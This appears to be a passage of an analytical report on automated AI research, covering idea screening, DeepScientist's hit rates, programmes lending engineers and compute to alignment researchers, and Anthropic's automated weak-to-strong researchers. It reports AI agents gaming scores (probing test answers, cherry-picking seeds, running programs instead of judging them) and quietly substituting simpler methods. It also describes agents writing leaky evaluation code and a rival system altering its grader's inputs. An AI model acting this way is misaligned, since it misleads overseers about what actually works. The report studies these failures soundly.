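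Foster and colleagues separately tested screeners on 1,000 pairs of solutions, leaving out near ties. Leading models that only read the proposals and earlier results picked the better solution 65% to 67% of the time, and combining three models raised this to 69%. Letting a screener also run small pilot experiments improved accuracy more, to 79% with five minutes per decision and 84% with four hours.

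Pilots use computing time, though. In the 24-hour runs, the agent with five-minute pilots started slowly and took about as long as the agent with simple screening to match the unscreened agent's final score. It finished with an average score of 0.729, slightly ahead of the agent with simple screening at 0.711. The unscreened agent scored 0.684.

### Whether this applies to alignment

There is little direct evidence on how well experts judge alignment ideas. Only six of the 43 ideas that Si and colleagues tested were about safety, and all 43 were prompting methods that a researcher could try within three months. Alignment was one of five topics in the comparison between experts and the forecasting system. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), both researchers and AI models often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments.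 So far, nothing suggests that alignment ideas are easier to judge than others.

Alignment ideas may well be harder to forecast, because the trained forecasters learned from thousands of past results on standard benchmarks and alignment has no comparable record. Mule and colleagues' models scored at most 49% on subjects outside language processing, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Both scores are above the 25% expected from guessing, but a forecaster trained on language benchmarks would probably lose much of its accuracy on alignment ideas too.

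Alignment researchers also often lack a clear score to aim for. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments, compared with human experts who had the same computing budget. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' results with less than half the computing time. The researchers then hid the scoring method on four tasks and tested two older models, whose efficiency roughly halved. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, but we would expect it if the models had been relying on quick feedback.

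A correct forecast of a benchmark result may not show whether an alignment idea is useful, so a screener has to judge that as well as predict the score. The highest-scoring of the eight projects that Si and colleagues reproduce is a human idea for making a model appear to forget dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model detects questions about a forbidden topic, such as biological weapons, and passes them to a program that answers evasively or at random. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology, accuracy fell from 71% to 26%, about what guessing would give, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 61% to 58%. The method succeeds by the benchmark's standard, but the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone who can run the model without the filter can get it out.

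Experts' opinions can't easily replace the missing scores. Kanke notes that in TASTE, an Anthropic test from August 2026, AI judges matched experts' preferences between AI safety proposals little better than chance. Poor judgement by the models may not fully explain this result, because the experts' preferences might themselves be poor forecasts. Conceptual work is hard to judge even after it is finished, and it also causes difficulty for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

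Experts can probably still reject ideas that are impossible or that somebody has already tried. These studies provide little evidence about that, because most of the ideas in them had already looked good to an expert or a language model. When choosing among plausible alignment ideas, a research group should give an expert's ranking little weight and, where it can, spend the time on small pilots instead.

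AI agents are making such pilots much easier to run. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code and runs them in parallel. On a task to speed up language model training, it got a valid result for at least 90% of the ideas from two Claude models when each model coded its own ideas. Each test produced a score that a computer could check. An idea about a kind of deception that appears only in the largest models has no such score yet and can't be piloted on a small model.

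## DeepScientist: 5,000 generated ideas and 21 successes

AI agents that test research ideas automatically can log every failure. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of such agents that proposed about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100. Twenty-one beat the published method they were meant to improve.

DeepScientist worked on three problems: identifying which agent caused a team of AI agents to fail and at which step, making a language model produce text faster, and telling AI-written text from human writing. For each problem, the researchers chose and reproduced a strong method published in 2024 or 2025, so the system started with a working baseline.

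### Proposing, testing and analysing

DeepScientist works in three stages. In the first, a language model reads a shared record of papers and earlier results, looks for weaknesses in the current best method and proposes ideas to fix them. A second model reviews each idea and gives it three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness, quality and how much could be learned by testing it.

In the second stage, the system tests the idea with the highest total:

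score = *w*₁ × usefulness + *w*₂ × quality + *κ* × exploration value

Weng and colleagues set all three weights to 1. An idea with scores of 80, 70 and 10 totals 160, so it ranks below a less promising idea with scores of 60, 50 and 70, which totals 180. This rule adapts the upper confidence bound, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain rewards. The standard version calculates its exploration term from how often each option has been tried, while DeepScientist uses a language model's estimate.

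A coding agent then adds the idea to the baseline's code and runs the experiment. If the result beats the baseline, the idea counts as a success and moves to the third stage. There, agents test it on other datasets, remove its parts one at a time to see which matter, and write a paper. Failures stay in the record to inform later proposals.

### What the 21 successes were worth

Of the ideas proposed, 0.4% succeeded, as did 1.9% of those tested. The project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 950 per success, which is two and a half days on all 16 of its GPUs. It cost about $100,000, or $4,800 per success. Proposing the 5,000 ideas cost $25,000 in model fees, about $5 each, which was slightly more than the $22,000 spent on coding the 1,100 tests.

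The 950 GPU-hours per success cover much more than the initial tests. An average test ran for about 70 minutes on one GPU, so 1,100 tests would need only about 1,300 GPU-hours in total, or about 60 per success. Much of the rest was presumably follow-up experiments and time when GPUs sat idle while agents wrote code.

The best method for finding the agent at fault was right in 29% of cases on one set of failures and 47% on another, up from 12% and 17%. The best text detector was more accurate than its predecessor and took half as long. In its abstract for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, *DeepScientist* compares two weeks of this work on text detection to three years of human research. But on the remaining problem, speed rose by only 1.9%, from 190 to 194 tokens (word fragments) per second.

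Some of the 21 successes may be false positives. If none of the 1,100 ideas worked and each test had a 2% chance of succeeding by luck, we would expect 22 successes. Luck is unlikely to explain the large gains, but it could explain some of the small ones, including a 1.9% speed-up that took hundreds of tests to find. The system reran each finished experiment, and people inspected the results by hand, but these checks would catch an invented result more easily than a lucky one.

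DeepScientist wrote five papers about its best methods, and three experienced reviewers scored them out of 10, where 6 meant a borderline acceptance. The papers averaged 5.0, close to the average for all submissions to ICLR 2025, and the best two scored 5.67. The reviewers liked the ideas but complained about missing baselines and too few experiments. If success required an average score of 6, none of the five papers would have counted.

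### How much selection helped

Weng and colleagues also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each of the three problems and found a success rate of "effectively zero", compared with 1% to 3% for selected ideas. If selection made no difference, the 300 random ideas should have produced five or six successes, and the chance of none would be 0.3%.

Some of the unselected ideas might still have worked. The system tested 22% of its ideas, so even a screener that caught every good idea could have raised the hit rate only by a factor of 4.5, from 0.4% to 1.9%. In that case, a random sample of 300 ideas would still contain no successes 28% of the time. If "effectively zero" means none at all, selection probably raised the hit rate by a factor of two to 4.5.

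Some of that gain may have come from learning instead of screening. After the system found a better text detector, it looked for weaknesses in its own method and found two more improvements. Ideas that built on an earlier success had a better starting point than a random idea from the first week.

### Most failures were broken tests

Experts examined a sample of 300 failed tests, and their findings are the most useful result for a theorist without engineers. About 60% of the tests stopped early because of implementation errors. Nearly all the others ran properly but gave no improvement or made the results worse.

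If the same share holds for all 1,079 failures, about 650 of them are almost no evidence about whether the idea tested works. The 21 successes then come from about 450 fair tests, a hit rate of 4.6%. Someone who can run five tests a year has a 9% chance of at least one success that year at a hit rate of 1.9%, and a 21% chance at 4.6%. Reaching a 90% chance takes 120 tests at the lower rate and 49 at the higher one.

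The 4.6% depends on three assumptions. The first is that the 300 failures are typical of the rest. Even if experts picked them at random, the rate could be from 4.1% to 5.3% because of sampling error. The second is that the tests that finished had no hidden bugs. Any that did would make the true rate higher. The third is that the ideas whose tests broke were as good as the others. They were probably more complicated, since Si and colleagues found in their 2026 study of automated testing that ideas a model had reasoned about for longer were less likely to run. Complicated ideas could be better or worse than simple ones.

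On these assumptions, retrying the broken tests would have been worthwhile. A second attempt at all 650 would have cost about $13,000 in model fees, plus computing time. If half had then run properly, we would expect 15 more successes. Having people repair the tests would cost much more, because *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) puts a human researcher's time at $150 an hour and an agent's at about $4.

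Another experiment, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), supports the view that coding was the main obstacle for agents in 2025. The researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5 the baselines and scoring code from each of five 2025 conference papers, but not the new method. In some runs they also told the agent the central idea behind the method. With that help, the agent got the method working on two tasks but still scored below the baselines.

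On another task, the method needed a second network to generate extra practice data for a simulated robot. The agent described the plan correctly, but its network never produced any data. The agent's version scored 71, while the original researchers' version had scored 4,101. Anyone who saw only the agent's score would have rejected an idea that was already known to work.

An agent can also quietly test a different idea from the one it was given. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have agents take an idea all the way to a paper, and three attempts failed. In one, the agent was supposed to combine two methods for planning ahead. Training hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, so the agent switched to a simpler standard method. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift". We would learn nothing about the original idea from a bad result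 with the simpler method.

Coding mistakes can produce false successes too. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, asked an agent to improve a method for spotting images that don't belong to any known category. The test code processes images in batches, and each batch contains only familiar images or only unfamiliar ones. The agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using the rest of its batch, which would not be possible in real use. A human expert would immediately see the problem, according to Miyai and colleagues, but a theorist who can't read the code might report the result as a breakthrough.

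### One week with more GPUs

Weng and colleagues also ran a one-week test of whether more GPUs produce more successes. They assigned each GPU a different weakness of the baseline, and the agents regularly shared their results. The agents had no successes with the fewest GPUs, one with four GPUs and eleven with 16. The researchers suggest that the relationship is close to linear.

These counts are too small to show that. If successes were proportional to GPUs, a split at least as uneven as one to eleven would happen about 27% of the time, so the results are consistent with a linear trend, but also with many others. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of quadrupling the GPUs runs from 1.6 times as many successes to more than 400 times as many. Even this interval is too narrow if one discovery led to several others, because the successes then weren't independent.

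The larger run also worked on more weaknesses, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from more computing power and how much from a wider variety of weaknesses. The larger run used about 240 GPU-hours per success, a quarter of the figure for the whole project. A budget based on either number could be badly wrong.

### Hit rates of other systems

Other teams have reported much higher rates. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 problems from recent conference papers, and it improved on the published method for 86 of them. The table compares its results with those of the earlier systems.

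| Study | Successes | Denominator | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 21 of about 1,100 (1.9%) | Ideas tested | Beat the published method |
| Miyai and colleagues | About 1 in 10 | Ideas proposed | Beat the published method after repeated improvement |
| Trehan and Chopra | 1 of 4 | Ideas chosen for a full attempt | Paper accepted at a conference for AI-written research |
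| Garikaparthi and colleagues | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | Runs of up to 12 hours | Beat the strongest baseline provided |
| Nam and colleagues | 86 of 107 (80%) | Problems, with up to about eight ideas each | Beat the published method on the full benchmark |

Miyai and colleagues' system could try up to 50 times to improve an idea, which also gives a bad idea more chances to succeed by luck. People had also removed some of the ten ideas before testing.

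The rate of one in 15 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 32%. Garikaparthi and colleagues also looked at more than 20 runs on one task and found that every method was a variation on the same approach, though the agents had given them different names.

Trehan and Chopra's success was an alignment project that tried to detect jailbreaks by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The method didn't work well, and the paper explained why. The project counts as a success if the standard is publication, but it would count as a failure in any of the other studies.

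ScientistTwo's 80% is a rate per problem, so it isn't comparable with DeepScientist's 1.9%. ScientistTwo tries two ideas in each round, for up to four rounds. If each of the eight ideas independently had an 18% chance of success, it would solve 80% of problems. The real average per idea is probably higher, because some problems are easier than others and ideas for the same problem tend to fail together.

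Nam and colleagues also show how much a success rate depends on what counts as a success. They compared ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, another automated system, on five papers. AutoSOTA reported an improvement on all five and ScientistTwo on four. The fifth paper presented a method for classifying medical signals, which AutoSOTA improved by enlarging the network and adding a common training trick. ScientistTwo also beat the baseline, on five of six measures, but it rejected its result because the gain came from general training tricks rather than its new idea.

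On another paper, about sparse autoencoders, AutoSOTA changed only how the results were shown to the language model that graded them. The resulting gain disappeared when AutoSOTA repeated the evaluation. Nam and colleagues built the rival system, so they had a reason to look for such faults, but a change to the grading shouldn't count as a better autoencoder.

### What better models have changed

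An increase in the success rate from 1.9% of tested ideas to 18% or more in a year would be a large improvement, but it can't all be attributed to better models. DeepScientist used Claude Opus 4 to write code, and ScientistTwo used the newer Claude Opus 4.8. ScientistTwo also worked on different problems, tried ideas on a small part of the benchmark first, and gave promising ones extra rounds of engineering. Comparing the two totals doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed.

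Si and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because they kept the ideas the same and changed only the model that coded them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result for 84% of its own ideas for training a model to solve mathematics problems. When GPT-5 coded the same ideas, only 42% gave a valid result. On a second task the figures were 90% and 78%. A valid result doesn't prove that the code implemented the idea faithfully, but a better coder can evidently double the number of ideas that get tested at all.

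Agents that code better still have other weaknesses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents managed GPUs and ran large experiments without help. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses interesting, but the agents struggled to find a new direction when experiments refuted those hypotheses.

Training a model to have better ideas can also make it rely too much on safe ones. Si and colleagues rewarded a model according to how well its ideas worked. Its average result improved but its best result didn't, because it learned to repeat two simple ideas that reliably ran. Those two ideas made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start of training and 119 by the end.

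All these limits may be out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that a failure measured on one model is evidence only about that model at that time. They gave groups of agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science, but no research ideas, and within weeks had more results than they could check. They estimate that a full review would take months.

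The higher hit rate hasn't made successes much cheaper. ScientistTwo spent an average of $3,765 and two to three days on each problem. If its failures cost as much as its successes, it spent about $4,700 per improved problem, almost the same as DeepScientist's $4,800 per success. Both figures include follow-up experiments and written papers, but ScientistTwo's also includes a simulated peer review and further experiments to answer the criticisms. Nine experienced reviewers rated 33 of ScientistTwo's papers about equal to accepted papers written by people.

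Success rates matter more when each test is expensive. Weng and colleagues think that large-scale trial and error suits problems with quick feedback, but that DeepScientist's success rate was too low for work such as training large models from scratch. If one test costs $10,000, each success costs about $520,000 at a success rate of 1.9% and $56,000 at 18%. An alignment group that needs large training runs would gain a lot from the 18% rate, if it also holds for problems without a clear score.

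## Programmes that lend engineers and computing power to alignment researchers

Alignment researchers who can't raise their success rate can still find more ideas that work by testing more of them, if someone lends them the resources. The clearest attempt to lend engineers was the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), a nonprofit that opened in July 2022 and is now called FAR.AI. Other programmes supply computing power, access to the internals of large models, or a salary and a mentor.

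### Engineers for other people's ideas

EA Forum's *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)* (2022) describes an organisation that hires contractors to help safety researchers. Its leaders, Ethan Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, were alignment researchers who had just finished a PhD or were still working on one. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no way to recruit them and no institution to employ them. Meanwhile, many engineers wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a way to enter the field.

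A researcher brought the idea and led the project. FAR recruited, trained and managed the engineers who built the experiments. At first it charged nothing and paid for the work from donations, but it planned to bill heavy users at cost. If more researchers wanted engineers than it could supply, FAR would choose the agendas it thought most promising. The first users were mostly the four leaders themselves, and FAR also ran a trial for two professors' laboratories at Cambridge and Berkeley.

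FAR advertised engineering contracts of six to twelve months at $50 to $100 an hour, or $104,000 to $208,000 a year for a full-time engineer, before equipment and computing power. The experts who carried out ideas for Si, Hashimoto and Yang needed about 100 hours for each, so one engineer could run about 20 tests of that size in a year. If 2% of ideas work, adding those 20 tests to the five a theorist could otherwise run would raise the chance of at least one success from 10% to 40%. The gain would usually be smaller, because many alignment projects take much longer than 100 hours.

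The arrangement predated FAR's public launch. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, had recommended a grant of $425,800 for projects on misalignment in language models. Perez led the projects and planned to hire and supervise four engineers. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment* dates the grant to October 2021. It comes to about $106,000 per engineer, roughly a year's pay at the bottom of FAR's later range.

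Soon after the launch, Gleave explained that FAR's longer-term plan was to lend engineers to a broad range of small alignment agendas and invest more in those that worked. A few agendas had large teams, while many others had only one to three people. Gleave thought some of these small agendas deserved to grow but lacked institutional support.

This is much like successive halving, a search method that tries many settings briefly and then gives the best ones a longer trial. It needs many first trials. If each agenda has a 10% chance of succeeding, trying five gives a 41% chance of at least one success, and trying 20 gives 88%. FAR.AI had only five technical staff at the end of 2023, so it could not have tried 20 agendas at once.

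One of FAR's early projects did go well. Its first job advertisement mentioned looking for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. In the summer of 2023, Gleave and a colleague, Tony Wang, presented a successful attack on KataGo at ICML. But Gleave was one of FAR's founders, so this doesn't show that lending engineers to outsiders works.

### FAR.AI's own research teams

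By December 2023, FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff, had produced 13 papers and did most of its research in-house, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It still collaborated often with outside researchers and let partner organisations use its computing cluster. The update doesn't include the number of research agendas FAR.AI had tried or dropped, so we can't calculate what share of agendas succeeded under its plan to back many and expand the best.

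The grants for Perez's projects also changed after 2021, when the money was for engineers under Perez's supervision. Open Philanthropy later recommended $645,750 for several alignment projects by independent researchers, with Perez as their mentor. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* records another $680,000 on the same terms. These later grants paid the researchers' expenses, which makes them closer to fellowships.

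FAR.AI also began making its own grants with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Its *Grantmaking* page lists four, including one to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for explaining the decisions of AI systems that outplay people at games such as chess. FAR.AI considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. This excludes theorists who have good ideas but no well-known colleagues.

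In 2025 FAR.AI secured over $30 million in funding commitments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says the organisation plans to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, and train at least 20 fellows a year. FAR.AI hopes for "3-5 major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, without defining a breakthrough. The plans don't include lending engineers. *Research Scientist*, a recent FAR.AI job advertisement, reports more than 40 staff and 40 papers, and says the organisation tests new models before release for developers such as OpenAI.

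FAR.AI doesn't seem to have publicly explained why it moved away from lending engineers. The closest it came was in its 2023 update, where it wrote that it wished it could help cultivate more research agendas but that its researchers and engineers had limited time. Gleave had also said in 2022 that FAR.AI might eventually bring some or all of its research leads in-house.

Gleave said in an interview recorded in 2025, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, that safety organisations often develop an idea and try to pass it on, but nobody picks it up. FAR.AI therefore works on every stage, from the first experiments to persuading companies and governments to adopt the results. This explains why it wants to keep working on an idea after the research is finished, but not why the idea can't come from somebody else.

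Gleave may not have considered the original model a mistake. The notes to an October 2023 podcast, AGI Show's *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave (CEO, FAR AI)*, list an agency to support safety researchers among his ideas for having an impact. The simplest explanation for FAR.AI's change of direction is that good engineers were scarce, and an organisation that had some had enough ideas of its own to keep them busy. Funders may also have preferred to pay for a permanent team. Either way, the change is weak evidence about whether the borrowed engineers had been useful.

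### A shared cluster

Computing power is easier to lend than engineers because it needs less supervision. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, opened a free cluster for safety researchers in February 2023. It now has 256 A100 GPUs and a team to help people use them. If every GPU ran all year, the cluster would supply about 2.2 million GPU-hours, more than 100 times what DeepScientist used to test its 1,100 ideas.

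The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that by November 2023, about 200 people had used the cluster for 63 projects and produced 32 papers. A year later, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported totals of around 350 researchers and 109 papers, with over 4,000 citations. It now accepts new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

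These figures show that researchers wanted the cluster and used it, but not how many of the papers would have existed without it. One of the listed papers found that a few hundred dollars was enough to train Meta's Llama 2 model to stop refusing harmful requests. A university could probably have afforded that final experiment, though developing the method may have cost much more. The list also includes work on detecting Android malware, so not all 109 papers are about alignment.

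The best evidence of an effect is a survey of users. Seventy per cent of the laboratories that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30% said it had significantly sped up their research. However, the published summary doesn't give the number of laboratories that responded. Those that got little out of the cluster may also have been less likely to answer, and people who receive free computing power have a reason to praise it.

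The phrase "current scope" also matters, because a laboratory that tested its method on a large model might otherwise have tested a smaller one and reached the same conclusion. Sometimes the larger test is essential, as it was in exposing HybridNorm's failure. We would need to compare each project's results on small and large models to know which of the cluster's projects needed the larger test.

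### Money, computing power and advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a broader programme in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. This fund, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants total £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project, and range from £50,000 to £1 million.

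Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the computing part was £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud service. An equal split would give each project about £83,000, roughly what the whole DeepScientist project cost. Some grantees will need far less. For example, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT lead a project that uses the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, and much of that work is mathematics.

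Others have a theory that needs a large experiment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which might make the result of training easier to predict. The grant lets them test the optimiser at a meaningful scale and find out whether it can help steer training towards safer models. They will need to compare it with a well-tuned AdamW.

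The Alignment Project also helps applicants turn an idea into a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), shortlisted applicants have four weeks to improve their full proposal with a research sponsor. After the award, a member of the institute's alignment team can advise them throughout the project. This support is useful to a mathematician or economist who has never run a machine learning experiment and might otherwise choose a poor measurement or baseline.

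The UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge their results. It said then that applications for another round would open that summer, but later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. It still expects to run other academic grants.

### Access to a model's internals

Some experiments, such as training a linear probe to detect harmful requests, need access to a model's internal activity. Commercial services usually return only the model's answers. An open model allows full access, but somebody has to run it. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just holding them in memory requires eleven chips with 80 gigabytes each.

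The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project supported by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers share copies of such models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes code on an ordinary computer to specify which internal values to record or change. The NNsight software sends these instructions to a server that already has the model loaded, and the server runs them and returns the results.

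A researcher could record the model's activity on 1,000 requests and train the probe at home. They could then change the activity that the probe responds to and see whether the model's answers change. NDIF contrasts this with an ordinary research cluster, which gives each user a block of computing time but doesn't easily let many users share one loaded model.

NDIF's public catalogue includes Llama-3.1-405B and smaller language and image models. NDIF doesn't appear to have published how many people have used it or how many papers have resulted. It still fairly clearly helps with individual experiments, because a researcher who can't afford eleven chips could not otherwise inspect a model as large as Llama-3.1-405B. Its main limit is that it works only with open models, so outsiders still need a company's help to study a dangerous behaviour that appears only in that company's most capable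 private model.

### Fellows with mentors and a computing budget

The Anthropic Fellows programme matches each fellow with a project and a mentor from Anthropic's staff, rather than assigning them to an outside theorist. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week, and each has about $15,000 a month for computing. They mostly use open models and public services. USC Viterbi (2026) says the next programme should start in January 2027 and last four months. AI safety is one of its five tracks.

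A four-month fellowship costs about $125,000 in pay and computing power, not counting the mentor's time. The projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities. A theorist with strong coding skills might join to test a related idea, but one with a very different agenda would have to look elsewhere.

More than 80% of fellows in an earlier group produced papers, which is much higher than the hit rates in most of the studies of individual ideas. Four months of full-time work is enough for about seven tests of 100 hours each, and at a 5% hit rate the chance of at least one success is only 30%. So either the fellows' ideas succeed much more often than that, or many of their papers don't depend on a new method working. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference, because a project that measures how often models deceive people can produce a useful paper whatever the result.

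Anthropic also reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on safety. This suggests the programme is good at finding and training staff, but the figure doesn't measure how many fellows would have found similar work without it. People who join Anthropic are also no longer available to independent researchers who need engineers.

### Objections to lending

Engineers on loan still need direction from the theorists they work for. If each engineer needs five hours of a theorist's attention a week and the theorist can spare ten, two engineers can work steadily, but a third would spend much of the week waiting. FAR took over recruitment and training, which saves the theorist time but leaves them with all the research decisions. The Alignment Project and Anthropic provide experienced advisers to help with those decisions, but the advisers' time is also limited,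 so these programmes can't grow simply by hiring more junior staff. AI agents that do the coding also need direction.

A second worry is that borrowed staff won't care enough about an idea to finish testing it. In Si, Hashimoto and Yang's experiment, about a third of the researchers who agreed to carry out somebody else's idea didn't finish. But we don't know how many would have given up on their own ideas, and an engineer employed for a year has more reason to continue than someone paid for a single project.

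FAR offered its engineers training, contacts in the field and the possibility of a longer contract. In-house research offers engineers more, because they can help choose the ideas. But an engineer who didn't think of an idea is less attached to it, and so has less reason to hide a bad result or spend six months trying to rescue the idea. It may be best for the theorist and engineer to agree in advance on how much effort the idea deserves and which result would end the project.

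It is hard to tell whether these programmes work, because they select people who would probably produce more papers than average even without help. People who apply to use a cluster often have a project ready to run, fellowship winners are usually already good at research, and nominated grantees by definition have a strong supporter. Careful selection may be the right way to spend limited money, but it means that not all of a programme's successes can be credited to it.

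### What a fair comparison would need

The fairest test of such a programme would choose at random which good applicants get help. The programme could accept the best applicants as usual, reject the worst, and hold a lottery among those reviewers find hard to rank. If there is a waiting list for its cluster, it could instead randomise who gets access first and compare the two groups before the second one starts.

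Researchers in both groups would list their ideas before the lottery and later report every test they finished, including failures and tests that broke because of implementation errors. Another team, without knowing who had received help, would then try to confirm the apparent successes. The comparison should include everyone, even those who drop out or find support elsewhere, because otherwise the programme could look better by losing its weakest projects.

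Such an experiment can measure throughput much more easily than hit rates. The table shows how many projects each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% threshold for false positives. The percentages in the table are hypothetical.

| Result for each project | Without help | With help | Projects in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a fair test within six months | 40% | 80% | 23 |
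| Finishes a fair test within six months | 40% | 60% | 97 |
| Produces a confirmed hit | 10% | 20% | 199 |
| Produces a confirmed hit | 5% | 10% | 435 |

A programme that helps 60 projects could therefore detect a large increase in finished tests, but would probably miss a doubling of hits. It would make sense to measure finished tests first, since more computing power or engineering time should affect those soonest. A programme that can't show an increase in finished tests is unlikely to produce more hits, unless it helps researchers choose better ideas or make fewer errors.

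The Alignment Project could already make a rougher comparison. It shortlisted about 40 proposals that it didn't fund, and those applicants could also improve their plans with a research sponsor. The institute could ask funded and unfunded applicants what they have tested since. The funded proposals were presumably better to begin with, so the most informative comparison would be between projects just above and just below the funding line. That would leave perhaps 10 or 20 projects on each side, enough to notice if most of the unfunded teams never ran their experiments.

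## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and the limits that remain

A programme that lends engineers can help only as many theorists as its engineers and advisers can support. AI agents are much easier to add, and Anthropic has started letting them run whole alignment projects. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one problem for five days. They got a far better result than two human researchers had achieved in a week.

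### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems whose answers they can't reliably grade, because the systems are better at the task than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels some examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

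The agents tried to raise a score called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's own accuracy. The strong ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 65% of the time has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

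Wen and colleagues used a teacher model with 0.5 billion parameters and a student model with 4 billion, which kept each training run under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents started with code for the human-tuned methods and reached 0.97 after five more days. They worked for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

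The agents had more time than the two researchers, who spent 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, if they worked eight-hour days. The agents could also invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. But at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, 112 hours would cost $16,800, not counting computing, so the agents got a much better result for about the same money.

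### What the agents tried

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings and code with the others, and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. Several of the successful methods estimated which of the teacher's labels were wrong.

One of these, which scored 0.78, weighed the teacher's label against the student's prediction. For example, before any training, the student might give reply A an 80% chance of being better, while the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on similar examples, picks B. By Bayes' rule, A still has a 73% chance of being better, so the method trains the student mostly towards A. It then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate how reliable the teacher is, and repeats the process.

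A simpler method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. A more complicated method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internals, without using any labels, for a signal that separated true from false, then adjusted the student by trial and error until it preferred the same reply regardless of the order of the two.

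The researchers had expected many of the successful directions to fail. This fits the earlier evidence that experts are poor at predicting which ideas will work.

Wen and colleagues don't report how many ideas the agents tried or how many failed, so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with DeepScientist's 21 successes from 5,000 generated ideas. They say two kinds of idea mostly failed: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and putting worked examples in the prompt. They suspect the models were too small for either. The agents' logs record every negative result, so Anthropic could presumably publish the full count.

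The agents did better when each started with a different idea. The researchers gave each a deliberately vague hint, such as to use interpretability tools or to change how much weight each training example got. A second team of nine agents got no hints, and most of them soon settled on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team scored almost three times as high as the humans, or somewhat below 0.7.

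Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference could be luck. But we would expect a difference like this if ideas that share a premise tend to fail together.

More detailed instructions seemed to hurt the agents' performance. In smaller development runs, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could choose their own. The agents that chose their own steps ran quick tests of an idea's main assumption before starting full training. Giving agents a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, partly because many ideas that sounded principled were ineffective.

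### Gaming the score

Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task that required the student to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. Others kept whichever random seed happened to score best, or worked out the answers to individual test questions by watching how the score changed.

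Anthropic disqualified these entries. The researchers had predicted none of the tricks, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting how often agents could check their score helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten checks over hundreds of hours.

Unlimited checking also inflates the results the agents got without cheating. The agents could keep whatever did well on the test questions, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on one test. A fairer measure is how their methods did on tasks the agents hadn't optimised for.

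### New tasks and a production model

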